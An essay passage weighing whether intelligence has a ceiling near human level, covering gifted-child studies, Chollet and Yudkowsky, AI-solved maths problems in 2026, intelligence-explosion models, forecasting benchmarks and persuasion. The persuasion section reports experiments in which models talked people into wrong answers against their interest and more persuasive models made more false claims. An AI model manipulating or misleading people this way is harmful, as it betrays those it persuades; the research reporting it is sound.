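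In 2008 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,586 participants from the top 1%, whom researchers had followed for more than 25 years. The higher their maths scores by age 13, the more likely they were to have a patent or a scientific publication, even among people with the same level of degree. A 2013 report from the study covered 320 people who had scored in the top one in 10,000. By age 38, 44% of them had doctorates, compared with roughly a quarter of participants from the top 1% as a whole.

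This has two possible explanations under the smoothness argument, and both weaken the argument. Either these people were all close to the optimality bound, and small differences near the bound have large effects, or the differences between them were large, and most of the top 1% were not close to it.

Still, the results don't measure how much more the most able people contributed. A doctorate or a patent partly rewards being better or earlier than a rival, as an Olympic medal does, so a slight edge can decide who gets one even if it adds little to what society gains. Children with exceptional scores may also have had better teaching and more encouragement afterwards.

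Evidence on the other side comes from Sweden. In 2023 Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol compared the wages of 59,387 men with their scores on the ability test they had taken for military service. Better-paid men had higher scores on average, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average score levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

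This looks like the plateau that the smoothness argument predicts, but it could appear even if extra ability always raised a man's expected pay. Suppose there are equal numbers of able workers, who earn €80,000, and other workers, who earn €40,000, except that one person in a thousand in each group earns €1 million by luck. Then everyone earning €80,000 is able, but only half of those earning €1 million are. Average ability falls at the very top, even though ability doubles the pay of everyone who isn't lucky.

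The Swedish plateau also begins at an average equivalent to an IQ of about 115, well below the limit of human intelligence. It therefore reflects how people come to earn very high wages, through luck, family background or a willingness to take risks, more than it reflects a limit on intelligence. A machine slightly more intelligent than a good manager might not earn its owner much more than the manager does, but the Park study suggests it could still make more discoveries.

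## Do speed, memory and numbers count as greater intelligence?

A machine no more intelligent than a good manager could still do the work of a thousand managers if its owner ran a thousand copies of it. Chollet would answer with premise 4, that speed, memory and numbers are not intelligence and that people can mostly get them through tools. The first claim is true by his definition of intelligence, but the second is about what tools can do, so evidence can count against it.

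### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three ways in which a machine could greatly exceed people:

- **Speed:** it can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- **Collective:** it consists of many smaller minds, which together far outperform any mind or group that exists today.
- **Quality:** it is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better.

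Bostrom calculates that a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a human brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Companies and scientific communities are modest examples of collective intelligence, and they do best on problems that people can split into parts, such as designing a spacecraft.

The smoothness argument, if it is sound, limits only the quality of thinking. Suppose the best possible conversion ratio is 5% above the human one, and a company runs 10,000 copies of a mind with that ratio, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. In one year, the copies would do 500,000 years of thinking, which is longer than our species has existed. Each copy would still need almost as many examples as a person to learn something new, and might seem in conversation like an unusually quick colleague.

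Bostrom also thought that a machine with any one of these advantages could eventually invent the means to gain the others. A ceiling on quality would prevent machines from gaining higher quality this way, so the smoothness argument would rule out an important possibility, though not the 500,000 years of thinking.

### The brain in its surroundings

Chollet's 2017 essay gives a reason to doubt that all this extra thinking would achieve much. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes its claim that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". A scientist who makes a discovery relies on notation, computers, colleagues and centuries of earlier work. Chollet wrote that the scientist's own thinking may matter no more to the process than one transistor does to a chip. On this view, improving the brain alone would do little to speed up discovery.

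As evidence, he wrote that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago never learned to read and probably spoke a language of fewer than 5,000 words, so the same brain achieved far less than it would now. He also wrote that people with exceptional IQs don't achieve proportionally more. Finally, none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed a mind greater than itself, and he argued that if that ever happens, civilization as a whole will have done it.

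In a reply published by MIRI, Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, yet people became far more capable than them. He thinks differences in IQ are a poor guide because nobody has had a brain a hundred times larger than normal or thousands of times faster. His best example is Go. Players built up their knowledge of the game over centuries through books, game records and teaching, which is the kind of external intelligence Chollet had in mind. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and surpassed all of that knowledge in three days.

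AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in those three days. A person playing ten games a day would need over 1,300 years to play that many, so the program did not learn efficiently in Chollet's sense. Its success shows that speed alone can replace a civilization's accumulated knowledge, at least where practice is unlimited and the winner is clear from the rules.

Yudkowsky also mentions a 1999 chess game in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online, guided by four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains combine badly, probably because speech carries so little information between them. The game wasn't a clean test, since Kasparov later admitted reading the forum where his opponents discussed their plans. His win is also evidence against expecting great things from numbers alone.

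The two men differ most over what would happen if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but their computers ran no faster. Yudkowsky guesses that progress might speed up about 50 times. A formula called Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows what such a guess implies. If a share *w* of the work can't go any faster and the rest goes *s* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *s*)

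If researchers think 1,000 times faster (*s* = 1,000) and spend 2% of their time waiting for experiments (*w* = 2%), their work speeds up about 50 times. If they spend 20% of their time waiting, it speeds up just under five times. Chollet is right that surroundings limit what a faster brain can achieve, but the limit might be five or fifty times the present pace, and his essay gives no reason to expect little or no speed-up.

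The computer scientist Boaz Barak, writing on the blog Windows on Theory, accepted the point in Chollet's essay that intelligence alone seldom gives anyone great influence, and cited William James Sidis, a prodigy who entered Harvard at 11 and spent much of his adult life in minor office jobs. But Barak thought that simulating even average people, in greater numbers and at higher speed, would accelerate science. He also rejected Chollet's claim that scientific progress has been roughly linear, arguing that scientists keep using their results to build better research tools.

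Crivello points out that AI companies were already paying good researchers more than a million dollars a year when he wrote, which suggests that intelligence was in short supply. The companies would have little reason to pay so much if surroundings were the only bottleneck.

### What people can borrow from machines

Tools can make up for almost all the limits of human memory and calculation. A phone gives anyone better recall of facts than any scholar had a century ago, and a spreadsheet never makes a mistake in addition. The main exception, which Towell raised, is that nobody can see all at once how hundreds of stored quantities bear on one another.

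Deutsch's point that people can get more speed from computers holds only for work they can hand over. A computer can take over any step that someone can specify, but the person still has to do the steps in between. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, expects that even when AI can perform every well-defined task in most office jobs, people will still do what is hard to formalise and will remain the bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, someone who hands 90% of a job to an instantaneous tool can finish at most ten times faster. A machine that could also do the last 10% would not have this limit.

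No tool lets people copy a trained human mind. Each new surgeon or physicist takes about 25 years to raise and educate. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A fast network connection can copy it in about half an hour, and the copy has every skill the original has.

Copies can also pool what they learn. During training, developers run many copies of a model on different pieces of text and combine the adjustments, so every copy benefits from all the text. People have to explain what they know, and the listener has to learn it again. Christophe Coupé and colleagues found in 2019 that speech carries about 39 bits a second in a wide range of languages. At that rate, dictating two terabytes would take about 13,000 years. The advantage is smaller once training ends, because AI agents working together today mostly send one another written messages,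 as people do.

Premise 4 could still hold despite all this if a person using an AI counts as a person with a tool. Chess suggests that this description is fair only while the person improves on what the program would do alone. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, people working with programs played better than programs alone. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against teams that included grandmasters, because they were better at choosing which program to trust on each move. Today a person who overrules Stockfish is far more likely to harm the team's play than to improve it. The team still plays superhuman chess, but it would be odd to credit the person with the program's ability.

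### Ten thousand agents and 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds becoming infinite at some point. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer, as one of its seven Millennium Prizes. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an AI system had proved that such a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

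On 1 September, after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved, OpenAI set its newest internal model to work on all the open ones. According to the company's account, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the agents reached their solution about 88 hours after the first one started. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes 10,000 agents working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

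The agents seem to have succeeded through the sheer quantity of their work, which a rough calculation can put in human terms. At three quarters of a word per token, 130 billion tokens are about 98 billion words. Someone who thought in words at the speed of ordinary speech, 150 a minute, would get through about 17 million in a working year. The agents' output therefore equals some 5,600 years of full-time thought, or about sixty mathematicians working for the whole 90 years.

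Mathematicians may well have spent that long on the problem already. If so, the agents did not need vastly more thought than people had given it, though they finished in four days. But the agents started with everything people had published, and much of a mathematician's thinking isn't in words, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the agents or the mathematicians used their thinking better.

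Adding agents helps most with problems that one agent could almost solve. If each of *n* agents has an independent chance *p* of finding the key idea, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 10,000 agents, this is 63% if each has a one in 10,000 chance, but only 0.001% if each has a one in a billion chance. In the second case, it would take hundreds of millions of agents to have a good chance of success. Agents can do better than this if they divide up the work and build on one another's results, but copies of one model will do worse if they all make the same mistake.

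OpenAI itself partly credits the model's quality. It says a "step change" in the performance of its internal model was one reason for starting, and Axios reports that the company considers the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI could presumably have run thousands of copies of Astra too. It has not published results for 10,000 copies of Astra or for 100 copies of the newer model, the two runs that would best separate the effect of numbers from that of quality.

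In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and novelist, argues that quality matters more than numbers. He finds that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but helps much less with harder problems, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop. This is an argument against expecting superintelligence from numbers. It is also awkward for the smoothness argument, because if numbers add so little on the hardest problems, solving one is better evidence that the model itself thinks well.

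A dispute over credit makes the result harder to interpret. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of starting work after learning that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denies the allegations. A hint about the method would have greatly reduced how much the agents had to search. Even a rumour that the problem had been solved would have helped, because it suggests that a solution can be found.

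### A counterexample and a proof

Quantity explains less in the case of the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, such as the one that moves the point (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²). A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches areas near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. Another polynomial map reverses this one by moving (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* − *x*²). According to the conjecture, every polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can be reversed by another polynomial map.

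By July 2026, mathematicians had a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Verifying it requires calculating one determinant and checking that the map sends two different points to the same place, which a reversible map cannot do.

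Trying every possible map in turn is hopeless, and running more copies of a program that did this would make no practical difference. Three polynomials in three variables, of degree five or less, have 168 coefficients between them. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3<sup>168</sup>, or about 10<sup>80</sup>, possible maps, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Something in the model's training or reasoning must have led it to a tiny fraction of the possible maps.

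This counterexample is better evidence of quality than the Navier–Stokes proof, though it is only one case. It doesn't show how many dead ends the model explored first. It also doesn't show that people lacked the ability to find it, since mathematicians who believed the conjecture would have spent more time trying to prove it than looking for exceptions. People could follow the counterexample once it was found.

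The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof found with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). So a person helped choose the direction, the part of mathematics that most resembles good judgment. "Outpaced" could mean that Claude had better ideas by the end, or that it worked through the remaining steps faster than anyone could follow.

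The proof has signs of both. The first version ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading 100 lines an hour would need nearly 90 working years to finish it, so no individual could have written or checked it unaided. A version completed five days later had 76,000 lines, which the same reader could finish in about five months. Since the proof shrank by a factor of more than 200, the first version must have contained a great deal of routine work, along with an argument short enough for people to study.

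All three results come from problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, even with notebooks, computers and one another's help. The results are evidence against the idea that people could already get most of what machines offer from ordinary tools. They are much weaker evidence about the conversion ratio because, as with ARC-AGI-3, nobody has measured how much the models already knew.

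### Office work

The same models do less well at ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning a research project, and marks the results as it would an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that most benchmarks leave out what makes such work hard, including finding the relevant background and using several tools. In February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his own job to AI, which failed every task.

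*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch gave 11 tasks to six models in October. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers the next round, in November. Once again no model met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models met the standard for a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two score nearly the same on Epoch's benchmark index.

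Running the models faster, or running more copies of them, would not obviously fix the faults that Hong describes. The models reused existing ideas, had trouble picking out the most important findings, and preferred their own work to better work by people. They also tended to settle for their first attempt. A model that writes a draft in minutes could write twenty and keep the best, but only if it can tell a good draft from a bad one.

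A computer can check a proof, so developers can train models on millions of reliably graded attempts at mathematics. No such check exists for whether a report has found the interesting result. This could explain most of the difference between the models' performance in mathematics and in office work, and it suggests that the machines' advantages in speed and numbers depend on the task. It doesn't support premise 3, because models that fall short of a good employee are still below the human level on these tasks, and their scores can't show whether there is a ceiling just above that level.

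### How far could the software improve?

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how much more AI developers could get from the same computers. Their paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), was written for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They hold the amount of computing hardware fixed and model how software improves from the day when AI can do all the work of AI research. They imagine this as replacing every researcher at a company with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, so the definition itself relies on speed and numbers.

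Their model depends on three main quantities:

| Quantity | Range used |
|---|---|
| How much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research | 2 to 32 times |
| *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| How much more efficient software can become before it reaches its limits | 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> times |

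The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of research the AI systems can do, but the next doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the last one. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2 times as long as the one before. This is about 71% as long if *r* is 2, the same time if *r* is 1, and twice as long if *r* is 0.5.

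Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years' progress, at recent rates, within a single year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress. They say the results depend heavily on guesswork.

The brain is a reference point for the limits. A common middle estimate is that it does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or about 10<sup>24</sup> in thirty years. Suppose the first AI that can do all AI research takes 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train. Software as efficient as the brain would then be a 10,000-fold improvement, and the range in the table would allow a further improvement of between 100-fold and a trillion-fold.

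That room for improvement is in computation, though, and the conversion ratio measures how much experience a system needs to learn something. Software could become a million times cheaper to run and still need just as many examples to learn a new task. So someone could accept the whole range and still believe that people are near the optimality bound. But after that drop in price, a company that now runs 10,000 agents could run 10 billion for the same money, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

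Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is far too weak for runaway growth. He estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure of strength were the same as *r*, *r* would be between 0.1 and 0.2, below Davidson and Houlden's range, and each doubling would take at least 16 times as long as the last.

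His most striking evidence comes from OpenAI, where the number of AI tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Experiments need computers, and more thinking doesn't produce more computers. This is a measured example of Chollet's bottleneck. The count doesn't show whether the extra thinking led to better experiments, so it may understate the benefit.

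Other researchers have found similar friction. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that AI progress has accelerated but that each further step takes more resources, probably because new ideas are getting harder to find. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding computing power and agents to a problem will bring more and more loss and repetition. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows mathematically that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time taken by each trip around the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero. Any fixed delay, such as the weeks needed to train a new model, would keep growth finite, though it could still be faster than exponential.

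More recent evidence supports the other side. According to Smith, METR examined Anthropic's internal data in November and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in the company's progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, because a computer can often check whether a change has made a model better. If he is right, AI research could soon improve suddenly, as mathematics did in 2026. Epoch's results suggest that choosing what to investigate will be the hardest part of AI research to automate.

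Naam's argument is about how fast AI will progress, and slow progress can still add up to a large gain. He expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology has, even without runaway progress.

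## How much can any intelligence predict and change in the world?

However fast AI improves, it may never do much better than people at some tasks. The research group AI Impacts describes two reasons this can happen. A task can be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses. Or it can be so hard that no mind could do much better, because nobody can get the information needed to find the answer.

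Roulette seems to be the second kind of task. On a fair wheel with 37 numbers, a child and an ideal learner each guess the winning number about once in 37 spins. This tie doesn't show that the child learns as efficiently as the ideal learner, so a tie on a task like this is no evidence for premise 3, that people are near the optimality bound.

It can also be hard to tell where the ceiling on prediction is. In 1961 Claude Shannon and the mathematician Edward Thorp built a small wearable computer to predict roulette. The wearer timed the ball and the wheel with switches hidden in a shoe, and the computer predicted which part of the wheel the ball would land in. Thorp put the expected profit at 44% of the money bet. Much of what looked like chance could be predicted from information that other players had not collected.

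### When errors double

A system is chaotic if small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster knows today's temperature to within 0.01 degrees, the error doubles every day, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 10 degrees. The error has to grow a thousandfold, which takes ten doublings, since 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. In general,

useful days = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(largest tolerable error / error today)

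A thermometer a thousand times more precise extends the weather forecast from ten days to twenty, and one a million times more precise extends it to thirty. An ideal learner with the original measurements could still forecast only ten days ahead.

No intelligence could predict a pinball's path over a long series of bounces, because small errors grow with each bounce. If each bounce multiplies the error by five, an error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres, nearly the width of the ball, after 12 bounces. Better measurement can't eliminate the initial error, because quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can know the ball's position and speed together.

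Weather forecasts face a similar limit. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics are useful for about ten days, and that cutting measurement errors to a tenth of today's level would extend this by up to five days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz had explained in 1969 that better measurements might bring smaller and smaller gains because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. If the first halving of the error adds a day, the next adds half a day, the next a quarter, and so on, all the halvings together can never add more than two days.

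AI has made weather forecasts faster and more accurate, but it hasn't removed this limit. In 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast, which learned from about 40 years of weather records, beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one machine. In 2024 DeepMind's GenCast, which gives a range of possible outcomes up to 15 days ahead, beat the leading conventional system of that kind on 97% of measures.

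In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim searched for starting conditions that would make forecasts from the AI model GraphCast match the weather that followed. With those conditions, forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. The limit on useful forecasts may therefore be longer than two weeks, but a real forecaster can't use next month's weather to choose the starting conditions. AI models may also miss some of the atmosphere's chaos. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that tiny errors grew far too slowly in a similar model.

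### Prediction and control

A good pinball player can't predict the thirteenth bounce either, but can keep the ball in play by catching it on a flipper and aiming again. Someone who could measure the chaotic temperature and nudge it back every day could keep an error of 0.01 degrees from growing beyond 0.02. They could control the temperature for years, even though their forecasts would still fail after ten days.

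Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to control a system, because small pushes have large effects. NASA launched the ISEE-3 spacecraft in 1978 to study the solar wind. Engineers later used small engine burns and five passes by the Moon to send it to a comet, which it reached in 1985. It carried far too little fuel to make the trip by engine power alone.

Control requires constant access to the system, though, and it is harder when someone resists. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who rolls a die to choose each move wins a third of the games, loses a third and draws a third on average against any opponent. A much less intelligent player can therefore avoid being outwitted here, though few conflicts are so simple.

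### Elections, wars and interest rates

Political events are harder to study than weather because nobody knows the equations that govern them. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala accepts that predicting further ahead can require exponentially more measurements, and that this may also be true of human societies. But he points out that the existence of limits to prediction doesn't mean that people are close to them, and concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

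Sotala also cites a 1992 comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. Weather forecasters and chess masters showed expertise, while stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and parole officers performed badly. Those who did well mostly got quick, clear feedback. Some of people's errors in predicting politics may therefore come from too little practice with clear feedback, rather than from chance. If so, a machine could do better by practising on thousands of past questions, provided it had not already seen the answers.

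The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people differ widely in how well they forecast world events. In forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, his team identified the top 2% or so of volunteers and called them superforecasters. Their forecasts of events 300 days away were more accurate than other volunteers' forecasts of events 100 days away. So ordinary forecasters, at least, were well short of the ceiling on accuracy.

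Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, that trained people are close to the limit in forecasting. Human limitations leave machines much room to do better at chess, but in forecasting, they think, most of the remaining error is irreducible because it comes from chance in the events themselves. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

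### How to score a forecast

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event's true probability is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup> + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can reduce only the first part. The second is irreducible, like the minimum loss a language model can reach. For an event with a true probability of 70%, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and someone who says 60% expects 0.22. Both would have to answer over 300 independent questions like this before the perfect forecaster's expected lead was twice its standard error, which is how much the lead typically varies by luck.

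That small difference could still be worth a lot of money. If a prediction market sells a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar when the event happens, someone who knows the true probability is 70% can expect a profit of 17%. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that better forecasters would hardly improve the average score, and the owner of a better forecaster could still get rich.

### Machines against superforecasters

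ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main test comparing AI with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from data series, such as exchange rates and counts of armed conflicts, and others from prediction markets and similar websites. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead. Their Brier score was 0.081, where lower is better, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101.

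By July 2026 the gap had almost closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best AI system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. Superforecasters still led the overall table, but if Cassi's system were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. The test therefore can't reliably distinguish these systems from superforecasters, but this doesn't prove that they are equally good.

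Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, but forecasters see the market's current price on these questions, so a system can do well by copying it. *Not So Fast*, a reply by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August with the market price. None reliably beat the price, and 442 did worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Two forecasters who both stay close to the market price will get similar scores, even if their abilities are very different.

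Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters' answers date from July 2024, when they worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Teams usually do better than individuals, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison gets less reliable as the human answers age. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

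Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more up-to-date contest in which a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI programs answer the same new questions. In the table, a score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won. The figures come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
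|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck (*p* = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every program. Adding more programs made the AI team worse. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so here the forecasters' quality mattered more than their number.

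If forecasting has a ceiling just above the best people, machines should catch up with them and then stop improving. The last two seasons look a little like that, but two seasons are too few to tell. A tie would also occur as steadily improving machines passed people, the way chess programs did in the 1990s.

The programs still have faults that engineers can probably fix. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) mentions that they can't read some web pages and occasionally make mistakes with probability. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks their main advantage is thoroughness. In half an hour a program can do research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This advantage comes from speed and memory, so a machine could forecast better than superforecasters without having a higher conversion ratio.

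Some people think AI already forecasts better than humans. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, believes a company founder who told him that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. That is like winning about 16 double-or-nothing bets in a row, which roughly one gambler in 60,000 would manage by luck at fair odds. It is hard to say what the story proves without knowing how many people tried. Several papers also report that AI beats superforecasters, but they test models on events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions such tests because the answers can leak into what the model reads.

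People can still sometimes beat the market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters with the prediction market Polymarket, using forecasts for 16 states from the day before November's elections. The superforecasters' Brier score (lower is better) was 0.086 to Polymarket's 0.101 if the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska, and 0.108 to 0.130 if the Republican won. So the market price was apparently not the best possible forecast. But the superforecasters gave Democrats better odds than the market did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all four, so a single correct guess about the national mood could explain most of their lead.

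The prediction about forecasting has therefore held so far, but only narrowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, counts both of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions among those already falsified or soon to be. These tests also don't cover everything people want from forecasts. The questions that matter most to someone choosing what to do are conditional, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says researchers still have to learn how well AI answers such questions.

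### Persuasion

Advertisers and fraudsters succeed by knowing what usually works, even though chaos in the brain may make a person's exact behaviour unpredictable. The limit on persuasion depends more on how firmly people hold their views and how much they stand to lose than on how precisely their behaviour can be predicted.

In a 2025 experiment, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had 1,242 people take a quiz while either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer, sometimes a wrong one. Quiz takers earned more for correct answers, and the human persuaders earned a bonus for success. People gave the answer that Claude argued for about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for the human persuaders. Quiz takers earned less when Claude talked them into a wrong answer, so it was persuading them against their own interest, though only on a small scale.

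Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage over people.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest test of AI political persuasion, with almost 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with an AI. The most persuasive combination of methods moved their ratings by about 16 points on average. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, but ten times as much computation in the original training added only about 1.6 points. The more persuasive versions also made more false claims.

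In an earlier experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested single written messages from 24 models on about 26,000 Americans. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models less than a tenth of their size. There is apparently a limit to how persuasive one message can be, which is the kind of ceiling that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. Conversations have a higher ceiling, because the model can answer each objection.

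These experiments show that AI can beat ordinary people at persuasion when little is at stake. They don't settle the 2025 prediction, which was about trained persuaders and acts that harm the person persuaded. Narayanan and Kapoor had already complained that people lose nothing by changing a survey answer, and little even by giving a £20 bonus to charity. None of the experiments compared a model with a skilled salesman or fraudster when someone's savings were at stake.

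### When intelligence is plentiful

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that people should think about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei listed several factors that could similarly limit the gains from more intelligence. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, some data do not exist yet, some systems are chaotic, laws and habits slow people down, and nothing can break the laws of physics.

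Despite the constraints he listed, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, about ten times the usual pace. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, thinks those constraints are a reason to doubt the prediction. He points out that Los Alamos, where famous physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, while about 80% went to plants that produced uranium and plutonium. He also cites research showing that doubling the density of computer chips now takes over 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

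The Los Alamos figures show that intelligence alone was not enough to build the bomb, but the lab's share of the budget doesn't measure how much more intelligence would have helped. Better physicists might have found a cheaper way to produce the uranium, which would have saved far more than 4% of the budget. The chip figures show that progress takes increasing effort, but engineers kept doubling the density by adding researchers, and AI could supply enormous numbers of them.

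The Covid vaccines support both sides of the dispute. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and US regulators authorised it that December. An infinitely intelligent designer would have saved only two days of those eleven months, because institutions determined how long the rest took. But people changed how those institutions worked. Vaccines had usually taken many years to develop, and most of the time saved came from money, urgency and willingness to run several stages of testing at once.

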